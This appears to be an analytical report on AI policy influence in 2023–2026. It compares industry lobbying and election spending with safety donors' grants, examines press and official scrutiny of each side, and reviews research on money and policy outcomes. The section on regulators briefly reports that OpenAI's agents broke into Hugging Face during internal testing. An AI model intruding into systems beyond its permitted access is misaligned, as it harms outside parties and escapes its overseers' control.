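The comparison depends more on which grants are counted than on the share of industry spending attributed to AI. Raising the AI share from 10% to 50% multiplies the industry figure by five, while counting all non-technical giving instead of only the listed policy grants multiplies the safety figure by almost thirty. In the middle rows, which are the most realistic, a 25% share leaves the two sides level or puts safety donors ahead.

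These rows are unfair to the safety donors, however, because they count the donors' grants but not the companies'. With a 25% share, companies would match the donors if they had given between $1 million and $21 million to think tanks, universities and fellowships for AI policy. That is plausible for a group that includes Google, Meta and Microsoft. Counting other safety donors would widen the gap again, adding $9 million to $17 million if they spent the same 6% to 11% of their money on policy as Coefficient Giving did.

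Comparing the rows also means treating a dollar for a think tank as equal to a dollar for a lobbyist, and there is no good reason to think so.

### Where Anthropic belongs

Anthropic's spending counts as industry money when sorted by source, but mostly as safety money when sorted by purpose. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* uses both methods. Its introduction lists Anthropic with OpenAI and Meta among the companies funnelling money into elections, but its chart puts Anthropic under "pro-safety".

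Counting Anthropic on the safety side greatly narrows the lobbying gap. It cuts the 2025 ratio from 9:1 to 4:1, if a quarter of company lobbying concerned AI. From January to September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent $14 million, about six times what the safety groups would have spent at the rate assumed for 2025. With Anthropic on the safety side, the totals are $8.4 million for OpenAI and Nvidia and $7.9 million for the safety side.

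Not all of Anthropic's lobbying budget should count as safety spending. In the second quarter of 2026, its lobbyists worked on export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards, according to Axios, and part of that work was self-defence. A fairer split counts the lobbying as industry spending and the $40 million in gifts to Public First Action as safety spending. This leaves the lobbying ratios unchanged and makes Anthropic one of the safety side's largest funders. Someone who accepts Sacks's accusation that the company wants the rules for its own benefit would object even to this split.

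In the elections, a much smaller reclassification changes which side is ahead. The November count puts the safeguards side ahead of industry by $42 million to $37 million. Anthropic's chief executive and five employees gave $3.2 million to Public First PAC, and counting that sum as industry money puts industry ahead by $40.5 million to $39 million. But the money paid for advertisements supporting candidates who want safeguards, so the industry total would then include spending on both sides.

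The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV Profit, describes both election networks as "largely backed by tech money". TNW similarly says that philanthropic gifts from founders, employees and company budgets all depend on the same few companies.

The companies also want different things. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation of AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, while Nvidia mainly wanted permission to sell chips in China. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped pay for the attacks on Alex Bores while OpenAI employees were giving Bores $86,000. Public First's Brad Carson had looked for donors at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*. By Tanglis and O'Grady's count, only about 30% of AI lobbyists in 2025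 worked for software and services companies. The rest worked for hospitals, banks, media companies, manufacturers and others.

Hillier (2026) agrees in *Capitol Hill Climbing* that technology companies pay for both sides of the regulatory debate, but he thinks they share several aims, including less legal liability, lower taxes and cheaper access to chips and foreign talent. "Industry" is therefore a reasonable single category for lobbying on those subjects, but a poor one for lobbying on safety rules, which is what the capture charge is about.

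### 2023 and 2026

In 2023, the year Politico's article appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $1.1 million on lobbying. Coefficient Giving's listed policy grants that year were eight times that amount, or nineteen times if the mixed grants, which went mostly to Horizon, are included.

Including the largest technology companies narrows the gap. The table has no 2023 total for them, but if they spent about as much as in 2022, industry's total was $8 million if a tenth of their spending concerned AI and $18 million if a quarter did. A tenth is more plausible for 2023 than for 2025, since far fewer organisations were lobbying on AI. The estimate for Coefficient Giving's grants in 2023 is $10 million to $30 million. So safety donors probably did spend more on AI policy than companies did when critics first made the charge, at least in the channels that leave records. Lazzaro's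 $69 million figure obscures this because it covers lobbying on all subjects.

By 2026 the three companies had spent thirteen times as much in nine months as in all of 2023, and both sides had added election networks. Leading the Future's advertising and the three companies' lobbying total $51 million, compared with $44 million for the safety groups' lobbying and the safeguards side's advertising. If Anthropic's lobbying is counted with the safeguards side instead, that side is ahead by $50 million to $46 million.

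Neither comparison includes Meta's state committees. By 22 June the tracker had recorded only $1.9 million of spending by them, and it listed two dormant committees holding $45 million and $20 million. Those two sums total $65 million, the figure news reports give for Meta's election plans, so the company's total commitment was probably nearer $65 million than $110 million.

The comparison depends on the date, even within one year. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* described the safety movement's super PACs as having less funding than the industry's. On 22 June the tracker still showed Leading the Future ahead, with $26.3 million to $18.9 million, but by November the order had changed.

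The gap could change much more if share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI create new donors. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said these donors could give around $40 billion a year (Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That figure assumes they would give away a tenth of their assets annually. If 1% of that giving went to AI policy, it would be almost four times what the technology companies spent on all their lobbying in 2025.

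### Totals that other people have published

Most published comparisons pair a broad figure for one side with a narrow figure for the other. The newsletter The Counterfactual, for example, compares $105 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's $310,000, a ratio of about 340 to one between a whole industry and a single group.

*The Influence Machine*, an essay from May 2026, compares over $100 million of company lobbying with $5.5 million in payments by the safety side's political committees, though these are different channels in different years. It also puts the spending on Bores's race at $4.4 million against him and $602,208 for him, about seven to one. Those two figures seem to come from different weeks. According to the tracker, his supporters had already passed $602,208 by 10 April, when his opponents had spent about $2.5 million. When his opponents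 passed $4 million around 1 June, his supporters had spent $3 million, so a ratio of four to three would have been closer.

Critics of the safety donors overstate their policy spending by counting other work. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of running a $1 billion campaign to turn the public against AI. The number comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps groups concerned with AI risk, and it covers all work to study or reduce existential risk from AI, including technical research. It also depends heavily on $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. In a post collected on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had left out this gift, which makes up 57% of the first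 corrected total and 43% of the second. If policy work received the same share of the $1 billion as it did of Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025, it received $60 million to $110 million over all the years counted.

The largest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project. It puts past spending by a network of effective altruist donors and people linked to Anthropic at $5.9 billion. Two thirds of that is the total of all grants Coefficient Giving has ever made, including those for malaria nets. The report also counts political donations by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and it gives no industry total for comparison. The blog Pixel Envy objected that Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with an institute run by Trump's former chief of staff, but the figure would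 be just as unsuitable if it came from a neutral source.

The tracker's June count avoids these mistakes because it compares independent expenditures on both sides up to the same day. By that count, industry outspent the other side by only about 1.4 to one.

### Which conclusions survive

Companies spend more than safety groups on registered lobbying under any believable set of choices. Reversing this for 2025 requires assuming that only 10% of the companies' $109 million went to AI, moving Anthropic to the safety side and doubling the safety groups' $3 million. The companies' total would then be $7.8 million and the safety groups' $9.1 million. But the 10% share requires Google and Meta to have spent nothing on AI lobbying. Ratios in the hundreds are too high, since the ratio would be 36 to one even if all $109 million had gone to AI.

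However the figures are read, most of the safety donors' policy money does not appear in lobbying reports. The policy grants listed for 2025 are a minimum, and they already exceed the safety groups' estimated lobbying spending.

The order reverses when grants and lobbying are combined. On the middle estimates for 2025, industry leads only if AI took up more than 26% of the companies' lobbying, or more than 44% if the grants were at the top of their range. Including any company grants would lower both thresholds. For 2023, the safety donors lead the three AI companies however the grants are classified, but their lead over the whole technology industry is uncertain if a quarter of its lobbying concerned AI. The election spending comparison is the least stable, because $3.2 million of Anthropic money or a few million dollars from Meta's committees would change the result.

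## Has safety philanthropy been examined more closely than industry?

Companies get more coverage, more permanent watchdogs and far more official pressure than safety donors. But safety donors can fairly complain about the kind of attention they get. Reporters and politicians have asked whose interests the donors' fellows serve, while routine stories about companies give little more than spending totals. Nobody appears to have measured the difference in either the amount or the kind of scrutiny, so the argument that safety donors are examined more closely rests on examples, and critics can find examples too.

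### The press

Most coverage of company influence follows the quarterly release of lobbying reports, because a reporter can write up the new totals in a day. Axios did so for the third quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026. Such stories rarely identify which lawmakers a company approached.

Politico's reporters instead traced Open Philanthropy's money to particular Senate offices in an October 2023 article, which also looked at where a fellow had worked before and mentioned a marriage. Less than two months later, Politico examined industry in the same way, which weakens defenders' case that safety philanthropy has been examined more closely. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that five technology companies were helping to pay for the AI fellows whom AAAS had just sent to the Senate. Two of those fellows worked for senators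 who already had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI, came up with the idea for the cohort. He pitched it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies that later funded it. None of the five companies gave money to AAAS's main fellowship programme that year. Tim Stretton of POGO objected to these fellows, as he had to Horizon's, and compared them to bank-funded staff working on the Banking Committee. Bordelon also found two fellows at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation whose posts were "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation called that arrangement probably legal and almost certainly unethical.

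The companies gave about 35% of the AAAS money, and the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including Horizon. If the whole cohort cost at most $918,000, the companies gave perhaps $320,000. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Horizon was about nine times that. Politico therefore looked harder at industry per dollar of fellowship money. If all of the companies' lobbying spending were counted instead, Politico would have looked harder at safety philanthropy.

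The Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Two fellows had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists favour, one of them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon said it takes no policy positions, and a person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

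This is the same kind of evidence as Politico's, a list of people placed close to a policy. Reporters have used it against industry too, as when Shaw set the Austin trip beside the House's draft AI bill. The Examiner also quoted Stretton as criticising "[the] AI [industry]" for putting its staff into Congress. The bracketed words turn a complaint about a foundation's fellows into one about companies. The foundation's founder had invested in Anthropic, but a reader would be unlikely to realise that the foundation and the industry were different.

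News organisations also have their own interests. The Intercept and the parent company of Mother Jones have each sued OpenAI over copyright, and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, licenses its content to OpenAI. On the philanthropy side, Coefficient Giving helps fund the Tarbell Center's newsroom fellows. These interests make press coverage a poor measure of how much scrutiny each side deserves, though they don't show that any particular story was unfair.

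### The watchdogs

OpenSecrets, Issue One, Public Citizen, POGO and the reporters at Sludge all publish regularly on AI companies' political spending, but none appears to keep a running tally of foundations' grants for AI policy. This is partly because of what they were set up to do. For example, Public Citizen's October 2026 analysis of the midterms, summarised by HR NEWS (2026), put corporate spending at about $737 million, a count that by definition excludes foundation grants to think tanks.

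Other trackers cover only one network. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, runs AI Money Watch, which follows Leading the Future's spending race by race and listed 21 races when it opened. Common Dreams announced it in *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*, but "dark money" is the wrong label, since most of Leading the Future's election money has named donors. The tracker does not cover the donors behind Public First Action, who are mostly unnamed.

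Molly White covers both networks at Citation Needed. She classifies both Build American AI and Public First Action as dark money groups and notes the suspicion that Anthropic supports policies that would help its business.

The people who add up safety donors' money are mostly opponents or members of the movement itself. Opponents' totals, such as the Bull Moose Project's, include a lot of spending on things other than policy work. Safety donors therefore get less regular scrutiny than companies, and the totals that are published are often unreliable. Defenders can reasonably object to those totals, but they are not evidence that watchdogs neglect industry.

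### Congress, prosecutors and regulators

Politicians have targeted groups that safety donors fund, though usually over something other than the funding. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate GovAI, a British research group that Open Philanthropy had supported for years. The department did not have to act on his letter. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), GovAI had lobbied officials, sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Foreign organisations that engage in political activities must generally register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, and GovAI had not. The group said it knew of the request, according to Business Day's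 *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

House members issued a milder warning over RAND, telling the National Institute of Standards and Technology that "scientific merit and transparency must remain a paramount consideration" when it funds AI safety research, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. In the same article, an anonymous AI policy professional asked how RAND could take money from both Open Philanthropy and the government.

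House Republicans sent several more letters in 2026, about foreign influence. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* asked the president's science advisers and the FBI about campaigns against data centres. In July, six members wrote to the Justice Department about groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). In September, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that two House chairmen wanted the tax authorities to look at nonprofits that oppose data centres.

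The July letter does not name any safety donors, but it asks whether groups that lobby on export controls should register as foreign agents, a question broad enough to cover some groups that safety donors support.

Companies have faced much heavier pressure. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served a subpoena on OpenAI, asking about advertising, users' data, children and other business practices (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). California's attorney general served another at the start of October over cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). In the main incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the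 break-in in September.

A subpoena can compel an answer, whereas the letters about GovAI and the data-centre groups only asked other officials to investigate. But the inquiries into OpenAI concerned its products, its security and its executives' investments. No leading AI company seems to have been asked in a public inquiry to explain its lobbying, its think-tank grants or its super PAC connections. The nearest case is a May letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about nonprofits' money going into startups in which an executive may own a stake. The committee did not mention policy, though its concern resembles the one critics had raised about Moskovitz and Anthropic.

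Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes Hawley's inquiry as a mild concession to public anger. OpenAI had given a House member only some of the internal logs he requested, a week after his deadline. So officials have learned less than the number of inquiries suggests.

Officials scrutinizing each side have also used evidence from the other. Hawley relied on an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) discusses Redwood's dependence on a Coefficient Giving grant. The House members who wrote about Singham cited an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations in American debates about AI.

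### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

The best example for the scrutiny argument is OpenAI's decision in 2025 to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, reports that one subpoena was delivered to the home of Tyler Johnston, founder of a small watchdog called the Midas Project. Johnston said it asked for every text message and document about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and for the names of every congressional office, former employee and potential investor his group had spoken to.

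OpenAI suspected that its rivals were funding its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors because Encode, a youth-founded group that had backed California's SB 53, had joined the case on Musk's side. He called having a sheriff deliver the subpoena standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode's people said the company had also demanded their private messages about the bill. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, denied any ulterior motive in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, and Johnston said his group had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

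The subpoenas burdened their recipients. Johnston said that after the news coverage, insurance brokers refused to cover his organisation. Thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reprints an account by someone at Encode, which had three full-time employees, describing the episode as "the most stressful period of my professional life".

Kwon's explanation may be sincere, since Encode had taken a position in the Musk case and litigants do look for hidden backers. But it explains less well why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Either way, OpenAI demanded more than any disclosure law requires. It asked a tiny nonprofit to name the members of Congress it had met, information that companies' lobbying reports don't include.

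The episode is weaker evidence about safety donors, because OpenAI was looking for Musk's money, and Musk owns a competing AI developer. It shows that a rich company can make small critics account for themselves in ways they cannot force on the company, but not that Coefficient Giving itself, which has more than $1 billion a year to give away, has been treated the same way.

### What the law makes public

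Part of the difference in coverage comes from the records available to reporters. The table sets out what each kind of record contains.

| Record | What the public can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly lobbying report | Total spending, subjects, bills, lobbyists' names | Spending on each subject, members of Congress contacted |
| Private foundation's tax return (Good Ventures) | Every grant, with recipient and amount | Who suggested the grant, and what a general-support grant paid for |
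| Charity's tax return (Horizon) | Total income and spending, grants it made | Most donors' names |
| Coefficient Giving's grants database | The grants it chooses to list | Grants it leaves out, including some by other donors it advises |
| Super PAC report | Donors, payments, candidates supported or opposed | Donors behind a nonprofit that gives, and subcontractors behind a firm that is paid |
| Advocacy nonprofit's tax return (Build American AI, Public First Action) | Total income and spending | Donors' names |
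| Company's gifts to think tanks | Whatever the company or think tank publishes | Usually the amount and purpose |

Lobbying reports come out sooner than foundation tax returns but give less detail. A company's lobbying in January becomes public in April, as part of a single total. A foundation's tax return lists each grant, but with an extension, a foundation that makes a grant in January can wait until November of the following year to file. Coefficient Giving's database fills some of that gap, but no law requires the foundation to keep publishing it.

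Safety donors' openness can expose them to scrutiny, because it makes their influence much easier for reporters to trace than that of companies. If articles about safety donors outnumber articles about company grants, one reason is that the donors published more of the information reporters needed.

Safety donors disclose more than companies do on this channel, but far from everything. The tax filings do not identify the people behind most of Horizon's money, which limits how far defenders can take this argument.

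### Undisclosed money on both sides

Nobody outside Leading the Future's network knows how much its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has received. By the end of 2025, the network already claimed to have raised $125 million, while its main super PAC had reported $50.3 million in federal filings, according to HR NEWS. Some of the difference may be money for the nonprofit.

The network also conceals whom it pays. Sledge found that it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the Republican affiliate, American Mission, paid $17.4 million to one called Summit Ridge Media Group, and the Democratic affiliate, Think Big, paid $21.3 million to another called Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies supplied services ranging from advertising to consulting. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May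 2026 that the arrangement breaks the rules on disclosing vendors. Its lawyer, Shanna Ports, suggested that some of the real vendors might not want to appear in public reports. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. In late October, the commission did not have enough members to rule on the complaint.

This arrangement leaves the donors visible but hides the consultants and advertising firms, whose names outsiders use to check whether a super PAC shares staff with a campaign it is barred from coordinating with.

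Public First's arrangement hides its donors. Koltai traced $24.3 million from its nonprofit to its super PACs. If the nonprofit respected Anthropic's ban on using its gifts for elections, all of that money came from people whose names are not public. The super PACs' known individual donors gave about $3.5 million. By that count, roughly seven of every eight dollars behind the safeguards side's main election network had no named source. By contrast, four named people supplied 93% of the money in Leading the Future's super PACs.

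Newspaper coverage reflects the difference. The Los Angeles Times could name Leading the Future's main donors in the first paragraphs of *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Four months later, in *'I got crushed'* (2026), it could report only that Public First had $20 million from Anthropic and "millions more from donors whose identities are not public". On disclosure of who pays for election advertising, critics have a better complaint against the safeguards side than against Leading the Future. Public First's hidden donors may not be safety philanthropists, but the group could settle that by naming them.

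### What a fair count would need

No one appears to have published a comparison of news coverage per dollar for the two sides. A fair comparison would include every article on attempts to influence AI policy from a fixed list of news outlets and dates, excluding stories about product launches or malaria grants. Two people would need to sort the articles separately, distinguishing quarterly spending tallies from investigations that name staff and question their motives. Koltai's study of video advertising is a partial model, because she applied the same method to both election networks.

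The result would depend as much on which spending is counted as on which articles are counted. In 2025, companies probably spent around $25 million lobbying on AI, and Coefficient Giving's policy grants were between $25 million and $45 million. On those figures, the qualifier "relative to what each spends" changes little, and defenders of the claim would have to show that safety donors get more coverage outright. That looks unlikely, since newspapers report company lobbying every quarter. If the right figure for companies is the $109 million they spent on lobbying of every kind, safety donors could receive less than half as much coverage and still be examined more per dollar. But most of that $109 million went to lobbying on tax, trade and privacy, so coverage of that lobbying would have to be counted too.

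## Does the side that spends more get its way?

The scale argument depends on more money bringing more influence. Political scientists have tested this for decades and found a weak link. In the best-known American study, the side with more money won about half the time, and whether a side was defending existing policy mattered much more than its budget.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

To avoid studying only famous fights, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active the best chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The resulting 98 issues, from 1999 to 2002, ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the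 people involved into 214 "sides" whose members wanted the same outcome, and followed every issue for four years.

The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the 64 issues where spending could be compared. The side that gave more to election campaigns won 47% of the time. According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

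The researchers argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. It won 52% of the 64 issues studied, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere between about 40% and 64%. That rules out 80% but not 60%, so the richer side may have had a modest advantage that the sample was too small to detect.

They did find one when they used a finer measure. It combined ten indicators, including lobbying spending, campaign donations and membership, and subtracted the opponents' score from a side's own. The table gives their estimates of a side's chance of success within two years, with other factors held constant.

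| | Defending existing policy | Trying to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource advantage at the 20th percentile | 76% | 17% |
| Resource advantage at the 80th percentile | 94% | 32% |
| White House not on the other side | 88% | 24% |
| White House on the other side | 29% | 6% |

More resources raised the chance of success by 15 to 18 percentage points. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders of the existing policy and had disappeared for challengers trying to change it. The president's opposition lowered defenders' chance of success by 59 points, far more than any lack of money did. The table also shows that poorly funded defenders did much better than well-funded challengers.

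Money mattered so little partly because lobbying by one side provokes lobbying by the other. Rich groups also often work with poor ones, so both sides end up with wealthy members. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in wealth. The richer side wanted change on 12 of those and got some change on five, about the same rate as for issues in general.

Lobbying money can fail to change policy even when there is no opposition. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, describe a campaign by telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills. No organised group opposed them, and the House passed their bill in 2000 with only two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, supporters attached the measure to a spending bill that the president vetoed for other reasons, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would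 have paid for it was gone.

These findings have two limits when applied to AI policy. They predate super PACs, and most of the issues concerned existing programmes, whose rules already reflected decades of lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that the wealthy may have won their advantages before the disputes in the study, which would therefore show little sign of their influence. AI had hardly any federal rules in 2022, so it was still at something like that earlier stage.

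The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that total spending on the two sides may cancel out while a small number of long-established groups still get much of what they want. If so, comparing industry's total with the safety donors' total could miss the influence of a few companies at the top.

### Meetings and free labour

The evidence that money buys access is stronger. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman ran a randomised experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group. The group asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the prospective attendees were campaign donors, but the group revealed this only to a randomly chosen set of offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices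 knew the attendees were donors.

The offices that knew they would be meeting donors were chosen at random, so the difference cannot be due to politicians preferring people who already agree with them, the usual problem in this research. The donors were also ordinary people, and none of them mentioned a huge gift to a super PAC, as Kalla and Broockman point out in a summary of the work. But the experiment measured meetings rather than votes, and it involved one group, one bill and the members of one party. An office may also have taken the word "donor" as a sign that the group cared a lot about the bill.

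Charities such as Horizon cannot give to campaigns, so they must gain access in other ways. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains how they might. It starts from the old puzzle that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes or change minds. Congressional offices invite think tanks such as the Cato Institute to testify, although few think tanks have campaign money to offer.

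In Hall and Deardorff's model, legislators care about several issues but have too little time, staff and information to work on them all. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence makes it easier for a sympathetic legislator to work on the lobbyist's issue, so the legislator does more of what he or she already wanted to do. Hall and Deardorff designed the model to explain patterns that earlier researchers had found, so its fit with those patterns is not an independent test.

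A fellow in a Senate office is almost a pure example of such a subsidy. At Horizon's current rates, donors pay about $150,000 to give an office a full-time worker for a year. On this theory, the fellow would help a senator who already favoured licensing to write a better bill and push it harder, but would not turn a sceptical senator into a supporter.

The theory lends some support to Deborah Raji's complaint that talk of extinction would distract Congress from other harms. If an office gets free help with catastrophic risk and none with biased algorithms, it will probably do more about catastrophic risk. But a fellow also frees the permanent staff for other work, so the net effect on attention to other harms is uncertain.

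### Why a small sum might buy a lot

Donors who fund experts early have an advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper on technology regulation, describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from those who have it, usually the dominant companies. A foundation can meet the same need by paying for independent experts, and each can reach many people when there are few of them. In April 2023, one RAND scientist sent his licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers.

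Small sums may also go further when the public pays little attention. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 65% confidence that lobbying works better on issues the public does not notice, and 80% that well-funded groups are no more or less likely to win than their poorer opponents. These are one reviewer's judgements, written for a community that includes potential funders of lobbying.

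Support from government officials may help a side more than a bigger lobbying budget. Baumgartner and colleagues found that sides with more committee leaders and department-level officials among their supporters did somewhat better, while sides with bigger lobbying budgets did not reliably do better. The correlations were weak, at most 0.18, but they suggest that a donor who pays for staff and research in the right offices could do better than one who spends the same amount on more lobbyists.

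Influence on which questions get asked is harder to measure. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about how AI companies shape policy. Interviews can reveal influence that a study of active lobbying issues would miss because it never leads to a vote, such as keeping a topic from being raised. But they don't measure how much effect each channel of influence had, and interviews about companies can't show whether foundations use the same channels more or less effectively.

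The early advantage has probably shrunk. The number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the public now takes an interest in the issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. A fellowship costing $150,000 a year therefore probably bought more influence in 2023 than it would now.

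### Why a large sum might buy little

Companies spend a lot of their money opposing each other. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that AI threatens the interests of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, all of which could try to influence an AI regulator. It also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, though it concedes that large ones have often exploited existing rules.

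Extra spending probably also brings diminishing returns, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI. Congressional offices can hold only so many meetings, and Meta had 55 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, so a 56th would presumably add less than the first. Visible spending can also backfire, as when the attacks on Alex Bores drew even more money to his defence.

Money can also have an effect without being spent, because a legislator who fears an advertising campaign may never introduce the bill that would provoke one. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who look only at money spent to police who study guns only in robberies where someone fires one. If a state legislator decided not to sponsor an AI bill because Leading the Future announced $100 million in August 2025, that decision would not appear in any count of outcomes. Weak correlations between spending and outcomes therefore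 don't set a firm upper limit on the influence of industry's money.

### Why blocking a bill is cheaper than passing one

A federal bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber. After that, the chambers have to agree on a final version and the president has to sign it. Opponents need to stop it at only one of these six stages. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill has an 80% chance at each stage, which gives it a 26% chance overall. If opponents win over one committee chair and cut the chance at that stage to 20%, the overall chance falls to 7%. If supporters instead make that stage certain, the overall chance rises only to 33%. They would have to raise every stage to 90% to bring it just above half.

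Consistent with this, existing policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four. The literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum reports 70% confidence that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for one. Baumgartner's figures support a weaker claim. More resources helped both sides by a similar number of percentage points, so the defenders' main advantage was that they started far ahead.

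Industry has this advantage when it defends the status quo against a new AI safety law in Congress or a state, but not when it asks Congress to override laws that states have already passed. If money were the main influence, industry should do well in both kinds of fight. So far it has mostly won the first kind and lost the second, which suggests that the status quo matters more.

### SB 1047 and the California law that followed

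In 2024 California's legislature passed Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them over failures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of its sponsors, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out large models without considering how risky their uses were.

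The opponents lost in both chambers, but they needed only Newsom's veto to stop the bill. The veto does not show that their lobbying persuaded him, since many people without a financial interest shared the reason he gave. Federal lobbying reports cannot show this either, because companies disclose what they spend on lobbying in Sacramento to the state.

In 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed the much less demanding SB 53. The safety movement had lost the bill it wanted but gained a law, and anyone who wants to repeal that law now has to change the status quo, which is harder than defending it. Industry's success in 2024 therefore amounted to a delay and a weaker law. Nobody can say how much of that weakening was due to lobbying and how much to Newsom's own views.

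### Preemption, 2025 and 2026

Industry's first attempt to override state AI laws failed. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use the Republican budget bill, which offered states a share of $500 million in broadband money for AI development if they did not regulate AI companies heavily. According to *Scalise* (2025), an article in the telecoms news service Broadband Breakfast, the link to broadband funds was partly a way around the rule that budget bills must concern spending and revenue. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

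A majority that large must have included senators who had supported the idea, so the vote is a poor measure of how close the fight had been. The second attempt never reached a vote. In December, after Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had objected, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the annual defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit".

In both attempts, industry had support from the president, Cruz's committee chairmanship and far more lobbyists than the safety groups. Baumgartner estimates that when the White House supports a change, the old policy has only a 29% chance of surviving two years. Industry failed both times despite these advantages. The failures are weak evidence of safety donors' power, though, because governors and state legislators of both parties had their own reasons to protect state authority. Industry's money may still have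 mattered, since without it the proposal might never have come so close to passing as part of two of the year's most important bills.

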